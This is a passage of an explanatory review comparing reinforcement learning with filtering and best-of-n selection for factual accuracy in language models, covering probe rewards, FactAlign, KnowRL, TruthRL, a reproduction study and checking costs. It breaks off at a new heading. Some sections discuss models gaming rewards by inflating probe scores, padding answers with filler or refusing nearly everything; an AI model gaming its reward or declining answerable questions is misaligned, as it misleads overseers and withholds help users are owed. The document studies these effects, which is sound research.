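Ramos and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other test sets, one more for German and two for French. RL had higher BLEU scores than reranking on all four sets. Reranking had higher BLEURT scores on two sets and RL on one, with no difference on the set shown above. They conclude that RL often outperforms reranking and generalizes better to metrics it did not optimize. That conclusion rests mainly on BLEU and two other metrics that compare the wording with a human translation, and such metrics can give a good translation a low score for using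 different words.

They also used COMET to select the candidate that agreed best with the others, as in Pombal and colleagues' experiment. Translations selected this way scored 0.8 to 2.2 BLEURT points higher than those from RL on all four test sets. This isn't strong evidence for selection either, because COMET and BLEURT may share biases. Without human ratings, we can't tell from this experiment which method gives better translations.

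Combining RL with reranking usually scored between RL alone and reranking alone. On the English-to-German news set, the combination recovered some of the BLEU points that reranking had lost and slightly improved BLEURT. On the other sets, it never had the highest BLEU or BLEURT when COMET-QE was the scorer.

On the English-to-German news set, RL training took 288 minutes. The RL model then translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes, the same time as the model without RL. Reranking required no extra training but took 183 minutes to translate the same sentences, so which method takes less time overall depends on how much text a developer expects to translate.

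### Correcting single claims with probes

A more recent experiment gives the scorer a different task. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. Their scorers are probes that read the model's activations. The system works in four steps:

1. While the model writes a long answer, one probe marks the parts that make checkable claims, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. Together, these two probes are the monitor.
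2. When the monitor flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt and can keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections.
4. During RL these scores become the reward. When the system is in use, they select the best of 32 attempts, which the system can insert into the answer before the model continues writing.

The researchers therefore use the same reward probes for both training and selection, and use the monitor to choose where to intervene. The RL reward combines the probe's score with a language model's judgments of whether each attempt is readable and relevant. They trained all the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the claims. Running the probes during the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas the researchers estimate that using Gemini as the reward would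 have cost about $344,000.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims, than the original model. Suppose that the original model would have made 100 such claims:

- The trained model makes 10 fewer without any help from the monitor.
- Another 35 disappear because the model writes more carefully after it has seen corrections earlier in its own answer.
- A further 13 disappear because a correction or retraction resolves them.
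- The remaining 42 are still in the answer.

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the effect of corrections on later text, which doesn't depend on RL. When Prasad and colleagues gave the original model the monitor and inserted its corrections into the text, hallucinations fell by about 31%. They also fell by 31% when the trained model wrote corrections but the system kept them out of the running text. Removing best-of-32 from the full system reduced the benefit only slightly.

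In this experiment, filtering the original model's answers reduced hallucinations about three times as much as training alone, and combining the two worked much better than either. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training because RL rewarded the model for handling flagged claims, not for writing accurate answers in the first place. The 10% reduction from training was therefore a side effect, and a reward for the whole answer might have reduced hallucinations more.

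In the full system, the monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, it therefore corrected about 12 and retracted about 20. About 15% of the claims the monitor flagged were not hallucinations, so the model sometimes had to reconsider a sound statement.

The original model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer and the trained model made 63.4, so the reduction did not come from saying less. Inserting corrections into the text lowered the number to 59.1, but this 7% drop is much too small to explain 58% fewer hallucinations. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

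### Whether the probes survived training

A model trained on a probe's score could learn to inflate that score by changing its activations. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model while they trained another copy. The trained copy could still have learned to use wording that the probes scored too highly, but it couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

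Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The success rates were almost the same, which suggests that training had left the probes' ranking intact. A developer can therefore use the probes without also running the original model. The test covered a single training run, and the researchers accept that more training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

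The probes were useful for selection even without RL. The researchers drew 256 corrections for each hallucination from the original model, then chose among them using either the probes or the model's own written ratings. Using the probes produced successful corrections and retractions nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations evidently contained information about good corrections that was missing from the model's written ratings.

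A more serious doubt is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and counted the hallucinations in the final answers, with much the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes would learn to do the same, RL would reward such claims, and the evaluation would miss them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. Having people grade the final answers independently, as in GopherCite and the summarization experiment, would be a stronger test.

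### Training, filtering and both together

The results of these experiments can't be averaged, because they measure different things and the experiments use very different amounts of extra computation for filtering. The systems under "Training alone" gave one answer, while most of those under "Filtering alone" chose from 64 or 100 answers. For translation, the starting point is the model trained on selected data.

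| Experiment | Outcome and judge | Neither | Training alone | Filtering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menick and colleagues, Natural Questions | Factuality: supported and plausible, human raters | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| Menick and colleagues, ELI5 | Factuality: supported and plausible, human raters | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| *WebGPT* | Usefulness: preferred to the imitation model, human raters | 50% by definition | 58% | 68% | Little better than filtering alone |
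| Roit and colleagues | Factuality: supported by the article, human raters | 27.3% | 56.6% | No comparison with finished summaries | No comparison |
| Ramos and colleagues, English to German news | Translation quality: BLEURT | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Ramos and colleagues, English to German news | Translation quality: BLEU | 35.5 | 36.0 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Factuality: reduction in hallucinations, Gemini | 0% by definition | 10% | About 31% | 58% |

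## Whether factuality training yields more truth or fewer claims

Prasad and colleagues' trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as the original model, so its lower rate of hallucinations can't come from making fewer claims. Other factuality results are often harder to interpret, because a model can raise its factual precision by writing shorter answers, declining more questions or adding safe but irrelevant statements, none of which requires new knowledge.

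### How precision can rise without new knowledge

Suppose a model writes biographies with 30 claims. Ten claims are 90% likely to be true, ten are 50% likely and ten are 20% likely. The model could change its biographies in several ways:

| Biography | Claims | True claims | Precision | True claims about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 claims | 30 | 16 | 53% | 16 |
| Without the ten least certain | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14 |
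| Only the ten most certain | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| The ten most certain and ten true generalities | 20 | 19 | 95% | 9 |

The last biography has higher precision and more true claims than the first, but it contains only slightly more than half as much information about the person.

Refusals have a similar effect on short answers. In the earlier threshold-filter example, the strictest cut-off raised the share of answers that were correct from 60% to 90% but reduced the number of correct answers from 60 to 27.

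A developer can get shorter answers and more refusals without training. A claim filter that uses the model's own confidence can turn the first biography into the second or third, and a threshold filter can decline the harder questions. A fair test of training therefore compares the trained model with a filtered version of the original. Both should answer the same share of questions and, in long answers, make the same number of relevant, supported claims. In the example, a trained model that wrote 20 claims, 16 of them true and about the person, would beat the filter, which leaves 14 true claims among 20. A filter with a search engine would be harder to beat, because it would keep all 16 true claims and nothing else if its verdicts were all correct.

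More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained with DPO could learn simply to write less. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required the two answers in each DPO training pair to differ in length by no more than about 10%.

### The published gains of FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

*FactAlign* trains for F1@100 instead of precision to avoid rewarding short answers. Its training method, which is related to DPO, needs only a label of good or bad for each text. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good if the evidence supports all its claims. Training runs for three rounds, with new samples in each.

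With Gemma-2B, a small open model, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, and nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, which on these averages would have added about 2 points to F1@100 by itself. The extra supported claims may well help a reader who wants detail, as long as they are relevant. With Llama-3-8B, more of the gain came from accuracy. Precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, and the number of claims rose from 122 to 133.

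F1 can also rise when answers become less accurate. In one variant, training Gemma-2B only on general preference data, without factuality labels, raised its F1@100 to 68.9% but lowered its precision to 69.9%.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, used RL on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also includes a point for correct format and the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short, difficult factual questions. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

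| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23 | 250 | 27 |

The main result is a 20-point drop in wrong answers, all of it due to refusals. Replacing 61 wrong answers with refusals is useful, but a filter could easily have done the same. Even withholding 61 of the original model's 239 answers at random would have lost only about one correct answer.

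In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the model an estimate of how well it can answer each question. They sample six answers from the model to each training question and assign the question to one of four states, depending on whether any answer is correct and whether the answers agree in meaning. They describe this state in words in the prompt and train the model using RL, with a reward that depends on both correctness and the state. A separate model then corrects the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

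In their results, "precision" instead means the share of correct answers among the questions that they classify as known, so a wrong answer to an unknown question doesn't lower it. On Llama-3-8B, FAITH reached 74.3% precision but only 45.7% truthfulness, which is the share of all questions that were either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused.

### Rebuilding five methods in their original setups

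In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of these three methods, along with FLAME and FactGRPO. FLAME combines fine-tuning on the model's own factual answers with DPO, and FactGRPO is Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' RL method. No method reproduced in full:

| Method | Results that held up | Results that did not |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biographies were 2.6 points more precise than with standard training (published: 5.6) | The win rate for helpfulness against standard training was 37.7% (published: 51.2%) |
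| FactAlign | The released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model | A retrained model scored 2.6 points lower than its starting model (published: 24.8 higher) |
| KnowRL | The released model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% | Runs with the released settings ended in almost total refusal |
| FactGRPO | None | Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points (published: 21.2), and supported claims per answer fell (published: rose) |
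| FAITH | In part: RL raised precision by 0.3 points on average (published, without the Wikipedia step: 1.2) | The model almost never declined a question |

KnowRL's result shows how misleading accuracy on attempted questions can be. The original model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got 9 right. The KnowRL model attempted 35 and got 2 right, so its accuracy almost tripled even though it gave far fewer correct answers.

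KnowRL's reward partly explains the refusals. A model with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average by answering and 1 by declining, so it should decline unless p is above two thirds. A model that knows almost none of the answers should therefore decline nearly everything, and several of Amatya and colleagues' runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. But when they used the learning rate from the KnowRL paper and included its first stage of supervised training, the model declined only 0.2% of questions. These results suggest that the training settings also matter a great deal, since the reward was the same.

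Some of the other failures have plausible explanations too. Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign without the general preference data, and in the original paper the gain also disappeared without those data. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and predicted a much smaller gain before they measured it. They omitted FAITH's Wikipedia step because its training data were not available at the time. The published gain was about ten points with this step and 1.2 without it, which suggests that most of the gain came from correcting finished answers, not from RL.

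Amatya and colleagues asked all five teams about differences between their papers and their released code. Only the FAITH team had replied when Amatya and colleagues wrote their own paper. That team supplied the missing data and confirmed that it had lost the settings for the Wikipedia step on Llama-3.

### The common test on one model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the results in the same way. To save computation, they trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. The short questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o graded the answers:

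| System | Correct, SimpleQA | Answer rate, SimpleQA | Correct, TruthfulQA | Answer rate, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 18.8% | 41.6% | 89.2% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 89.2% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 18.7% | 43.5% | 88.9% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 17.8% | 40.3% | 87.6% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 58.6% | 23.1% | 63.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 100% | 17.0% | 97.1% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model. FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers to the 1,000 SimpleQA questions, but also 380 more wrong ones. FLAME gave 2 fewer correct answers and 37 fewer wrong ones. A slightly stricter threshold filter might have a similar effect. The untrained model already declined 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left little room to improve by declining more.

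For long answers, the researchers used VeriScore to count supported claims, and had a language model judge whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. These are the results for about 490 biographies:

| System | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Relevant supported claims | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
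| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

In the last two columns, an irrelevant claim earns no credit even if it is true. Only two results are significantly better than the untrained model's. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which comes from answers that average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The other is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, which is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20. On a second set of prompts, 253 general requests for factual information, no method was significantly better than the untrained model on any of these measures.

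### Length, format and filler

Amatya and colleagues attribute much of this to the rewards. FactGRPO's main reward, S / (1 + T), counts every supported claim, including those that don't address the question, which they call filler. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model generated a statement that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance.

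That example comes from a first run without the relevance term. Adding the term made little difference, because it can add at most 0.1 to the reward and averaged only about 0.03. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained for much longer, and the same term raised the win rate by 11 points, so 400 steps may have been too few for it to have an effect.

The methods that gave long answers included filler in 36% to 46% of their biographies, and FactGRPO was at the low end with 36%. The untrained model writes filler too. Removing irrelevant claims reduced its supported claims by 12% on biographies and 20% on the general requests, compared with 11% and 25% for FactGRPO. FactGRPO's reward clearly allows filler, but these figures are weak evidence that training with that reward made the problem worse.

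FAITH's three-word answers have a simpler cause, its supervised training on short reference answers to quiz questions. The biographies had already shrunk to three words before RL began. Amatya and colleagues criticize FAITH for this because its title and introduction present it as a general method. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so the long-answer results show where the method doesn't work and are weak evidence of how it performs on its intended task.

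Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers above the other models' answers, but only because those failed its format check.

On-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training, and offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, gave similar results. FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH are on-policy, while FLAME and FactAlign are offline. For the four methods that begin with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 percentage points. In FactGRPO, RL corrected 38 wrong answers on TruthfulQA but made 42 right answers wrong. Amatya and colleagues think the supervised stage sets the length and format of the answers and leaves little for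 the later stage to change.

Another explanation, at least for FactGRPO, is that the RL stage may have been too short to work. The average reward barely moved during its 400 steps. *FactAlign*, with more training, found that new samples did matter. Its F1@100 was 77.1% after one round and 86.5% after three.

### How reliable the claim counts are

The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The ranking also changed, and FactGRPO became significantly better than the untrained model. The finding that no method helps therefore depends partly on which source is used to check the claims.

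Claim extraction also varies between runs. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half. It sometimes counted a song title alone as a claim, or counted nearly identical claims several times. Scoring conventions can matter even more. FAITH's precision on the general requests is 10% because answers without claims score zero. Leaving out those answers would raise it to 78%.

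For short answers, results depend heavily on which model judges them. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

To check VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision, and a claim filter based on its verdicts would delete many supported claims.

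The relevance labels had a similar bias. The two researchers confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant and 55% of those labelled irrelevant, so there is probably less filler than the automatic labels suggest. Both co-wrote the study, and a larger audit by outsiders would be more convincing.

### Limits of the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once, on a single model with 8 billion parameters. Using a different random seed, or training all the parameters instead of small adapters, could give different results. A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that a method has no effect.

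FLAME may have had a particular disadvantage in the common test. It relies on training a model on its own answers, but the test trained Llama-3.1-8B on reused answers from Llama-2-70B.

FactGRPO is the most important open case. In the original experiment, training raised both precision and the number of supported claims. A filter can't do both, because deleting claims never increases the number of supported ones. The extra claims probably weren't mostly filler, since the win rate was also above 50%. The reproduction found no such improvement after a tenth of the training, which casts some doubt on the original result but doesn't refute it.

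The reproduction also compares the trained models only with the untrained model's unfiltered answers, so even a clear gain would not have shown that training works better than filtering.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Other recent work rewards refusals openly and reports how often the model declines. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer when p is above 50%. The researchers trained two models with GRPO on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average results before and after training:

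| Model | Documents | Correct | Answer rate | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 32.1% → 31.0% | 85% → 52% | 38% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 37.7% → 44.4% | 92% → 63% | 41% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 22.7% → 18.6% | 84% → 32% | 27% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 38.6% → 37.6% | 85% → 52% | 45% → 72% |

In three of the four cases, the models gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Only Llama with documents gave more correct answers. A threshold filter on single answers couldn't have done that, and the most likely explanation is that the model learned to use the documents better.

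Choosing the right questions to decline is also difficult. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches the model to say "I don't know" to training questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Without documents, the R-Tuning version of Llama answered 53% of the questions, almost the same share as TruthRL, but only 37% of its answers were correct. Declining questions at random would have done about as well. To match TruthRL, a threshold filter on the untrained Llama would need a scorer good enough to withhold about 33 wrong answers and only one right answer per 100 questions.

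The gain is smaller when the model knows very little. Ren and colleagues also trained their two reasoning models with TruthRL's reward and tested them on 300 SimpleQA questions. One gave 7 correct answers both before and after training, while its wrong answers fell from 229 to 168.

The reward for declining determines how cautious the model becomes. With documents, on the question set used for training, Llama gave these results:

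| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if p is above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions and only one correct answer. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 4 wrong answers but also 6 correct ones. A threshold filter has the same kind of trade-off.

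Wei and colleagues also improved the untrained Llama by drawing several answers and returning the most common one. As the number of draws increased, it gave more correct answers, fewer wrong ones and more refusals. Their main comparison with TruthRL includes neither this method nor a threshold filter set to the same answer rate, so it can't show how much of TruthRL's gain requires training.

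## What each approach costs

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, returning the most common of several answers improved Llama's results without further training, but the system had to generate several answers to every question. With training, most of the computation happens before anyone uses the model.

### One-off costs and costs per question

The developer pays once for training, which involves generating answers, scoring them and updating the model's parameters. Best-of-n sampling requires no training, but the developer pays for n answers and n scores per question for as long as the system is in use. For each question, a claim filter requires one answer, a check of every claim in it and usually another language model call to merge the surviving claims.

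A threshold filter needs only one answer and one score per question, but it lowers the answer rate. If an answer costs $0.002 and a score costs $0.01, the system spends $1.20 on the 100 questions in the earlier example, whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it shows 57 correct answers, which works out to 2.1 cents per correct answer. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 reduces the number of correct answers shown to 27 and increases the cost of each to 4.4 cents.

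Refusals can cost much more than scoring if staff have to answer the declined questions. At $2 per question, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 30 refusals and $60, while scoring all 100 answers costs $1. Questions that a model has learned to decline also cost $2 each if staff answer them.

### The break-even number of questions

Let C be the cost of training, a the cost of an answer and s the cost of a score. Each question costs a with a trained model and n·a + n·s with best-of-n sampling from the original model. Training therefore pays for itself after

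N = C / ((n − 1)·a + n·s)

questions. As an illustration with invented prices, let an answer cost $0.002, a score $0.01 and training $10,000, and let n be 16. Best-of-16 then costs an extra 15 × $0.002 + 16 × $0.01 = $0.19 per question, and the break-even number is about 53,000. A service with 1,000 questions a day reaches it in less than two months, and one with 20 a day needs more than seven years.

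The price of a score changes the result enormously:

| Cost of one score | Extra cost per question | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | $0.03 | 316,000 |
| $0.001 | $0.05 | 217,000 |
| $0.01 | $0.19 | 53,000 |
| $0.10 | $1.63 | 6,100 |
| $0.50 | $8.03 | 1,200 |

The last rows are too favourable to training, because training also uses scores. In their factuality experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored 30,000 answers to choose examples for fine-tuning and about 16,000 more during RL. These 46,000 scores would cost $460 at one cent each and $23,000 at 50 cents. If the $10,000 in the illustration includes the $460, a 50-cent score raises the training cost to about $32,500 and the break-even number of questions from 1,200 to about 4,100. The break-even number can't fall below about 2,900 however expensive scores become, because best-of-16 also uses about 46,000 scores to answer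 2,900 questions.

The formula also assumes that an answer from the trained model costs no more than one from the original. That may be wrong if the model has learned to write out its reasoning first, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model did. If this raised the cost of an answer from $0.002 to $0.006, the comparison with best-of-16 would hardly change at one cent per score. But a threshold filter using scores that cost $0.0001 each would cost only $0.0021 per question, so training would never pay for itself.

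Developers can also save money by using best-of-n only on questions where mistakes matter. If 5% of questions qualify, the break-even number in the main illustration rises to about a million questions in total. For Ramos and colleagues' translation system, the same calculation in minutes instead of dollars gives about 4,900 sentences.

The break-even number doesn't account for the quality of the answers. In the GopherCite experiment, best-of-64 gave many more acceptable answers to Natural Questions than RL did, so a developer would have had to decide whether RL's answers, which take less compute to generate, were good enough.

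### Why checking facts costs more than writing

A reward model scores an answer in one pass, but a claim checker takes many steps. According to *VeriFastScore*, the claim checker VeriScore handles a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims with 14 calls to a model that extracts claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to a model that verifies them. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text such systems process. VeriScore used about 31,000 tokens per answer to check answers averaging 465 words. An answer of that length has roughly 600 tokens, so checking it took about 50 times as many tokens as writing it. Most of the tokens used for checking were input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens, so the difference in price would be smaller.

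SAFE is more expensive still. It can need 13 calls for a single claim: two to rewrite the claim and judge its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run the searches and one for the verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured its cost against that of FActScore and of their own checker, BAFE. They also had three people label 786 facts from biographies:

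| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.021 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.493 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.067 | 7.2 minutes |

With best-of-16 sampling, checking the answers with SAFE would alone cost almost $8 per question, or almost $0.50 per answer. Human checkers are much more expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues put their cost at $4 per answer, citing an estimate from the FActScore paper.

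BAFE first compares each claim with Wikipedia and runs one Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support it. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and they suspect that the extra text sometimes misled the model that gave the verdict. Their comparison covers only biographies and favours their own system, but it suggests that more expensive checking isn't always better.

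### Cheaper claim checking

Newer checkers save money mainly by searching less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, and Wang and colleagues both counted searches per answer, on different sets of answers:

| Checker | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 94.0 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 33.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| ElementCheck | not tested | 21.3 |
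| FastFact | not tested | 4.7 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | not tested |

*VeriFastScore* searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, then extracts and verifies all the claims in one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. This makes it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores for whole answers correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for different language models correlate at 0.94. Its verdicts on individual claims are less reliable. It gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% the opposite label, and it missed most of the rest. It is therefore a better substitute for VeriScore when comparing models than when choosing which claims to delete.

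Zheng and colleagues trained a model, EAVer, to manage the whole check. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about an entire group, it judges those claims without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence and writes a short note it can reuse for related claims. On answers labelled by people, removing the confidence step raised the number of searches from 4.1 to 7.7, and removing the notes raised it to 5.7.

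On those answers, EAVer accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%, and a filter using any of them would let those claims through. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% without searching, so a strong model's own knowledge can replace many searches, at least for facts known when it was trained.

ElementCheck checks whole sentences. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, and examines the connections separately only if the map is complicated. This reduced the share of sentences needing a second check from 59% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy. But a verdict on a whole sentence is less useful for filtering claims, because the filter would have to delete the true parts of the sentence along with the false ones. FastFact needs few searches because it relies heavily on the underlying model's stored knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, it gave verdicts on only 44% of sentences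 on average.

*FactAlign* saved money by searching Wikipedia instead of Google, though Wikipedia supported far fewer claims than web searches did in Amatya and colleagues' test.

Developers can also ask for shorter answers, which contain fewer claims to check but tell the reader less. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's shorter biographies were slightly more accurate, with a factual precision of 94.5% at about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at about 500.

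### Checking claims during training

Training methods differ in how quickly they need scores as well as in how many. The stages of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment show both:

| Stage | Answers scored | H100 GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best of ten | 30,000 | 8 |
| DPO | 40,000 | 16 |
| RL | 16,000 | 32, plus 8 to write answers |

RL used the fewest scores but needed them during training. For fine-tuning and DPO, developers can score all the answers beforehand, at whatever pace is cheapest. At VeriScore's original speed of two minutes per answer, checking 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the extraction, searches and verification in parallel, which reduced the time to less than five seconds per answer, or 22 hours in total. This required 32 of the RL run's 72 GPUs just for checking claims. Prasad and colleagues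 avoided most of this expense by using probes as the reward, at about 1% of the estimated cost of using Gemini.

### Making best-of-n cheaper

Best-of-n uses most of its computation on answers that the user never sees. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, save some of that computation by stopping weak answers early. Their system starts generating far more answers than a GPU has the memory to finish, possibly thousands. Each time the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the system stops the lowest-scoring ones, for example the bottom half.

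Stopping low-scoring answers early can save compute because early scores partly predict final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer whose score at that point was below that of the eventual best answer would have saved about 85% of the tokens. In practice, the best answer isn't known that early, so the cutoff has to be estimated.

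With Llama-3-8B, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the scores that speculative rejection achieved on one GPU in a similar time. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo and averaged over three models, speculative rejection's answers beat those from best-of-120 66% of the time, while answers from best-of-3,840 beat them 63% of the time. Reward scores improved less for an instruction-tuned model, because its answers were shorter and left fewer chances to stop them early.

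These savings apply only when n is very large. A single GPU in the experiment could finish 120 answers at once, so best-of-16 would never fill its memory and the system would never stop an answer early. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a method whose savings don't depend on the memory filling up. The model begins all n answers, estimates early which is most likely to be correct, and finishes only that one. If 16 answers would each have 600 tokens and the model chooses after writing 60 tokens of each, it writes 1,500 tokens instead of 9,600. The method needs no separate scorer, but without one it has no outside evidence to correct a confident mistake.

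Early stopping may work less well for factuality, because an early error may be a weak sign of later ones. When Zhao and colleagues inserted an error into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the error).

When scoring is the main expense, scoring fewer answers helps more. In the illustration, a reward model costing $0.0001 per answer could narrow 16 answers to two, and a one-cent claim check could choose between them. This lowers the extra cost per question from $0.19 to about $0.05 and raises the break-even number to about 194,000. Alternatively, answers can be drawn one at a time until one passes a cut-off. If 60% pass, this takes 1.7 draws on average and adds less than two cents per question. Both options save money but make the selection less thorough, because the claim check is never run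 on most of the 16 possible answers.

### Retraining, engineering and lost abilities

Facts change after a model is trained. Liu and colleagues' survey uses a running example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa. A filter that searches the web can withhold the outdated name without retraining, but it can't supply the new one. Training on a search-based score while Zuma was president would have rewarded his name, and the model might keep giving that answer until someone retrained it.

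A developer may also have to repeat the training to use a better scorer or a newer base model, whereas a filter needs at most a new cut-off. If the developer repeats the training every three months, the model in the illustration has to answer nearly 600 questions a day to break even before it is replaced.

Best-of-n is also simpler to set up. Sun and colleagues point out that its only setting is n, which the developer can change at any time. RL runs can fail, as several of Amatya and colleagues' did, and the training cost in the break-even formula should include failed runs. However, best-of-n with a claim checker needs a checking service that is available whenever people use the model, while a training run needs one only until it ends.

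Protecting a model's other abilities also takes extra testing and computation. RL on VeriScore made Qwen3-8B noticeably less helpful in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, so a developer has to test general abilities after each run. The relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to their reward required a language model to write a second answer and compare the two.

### The wait before the first word

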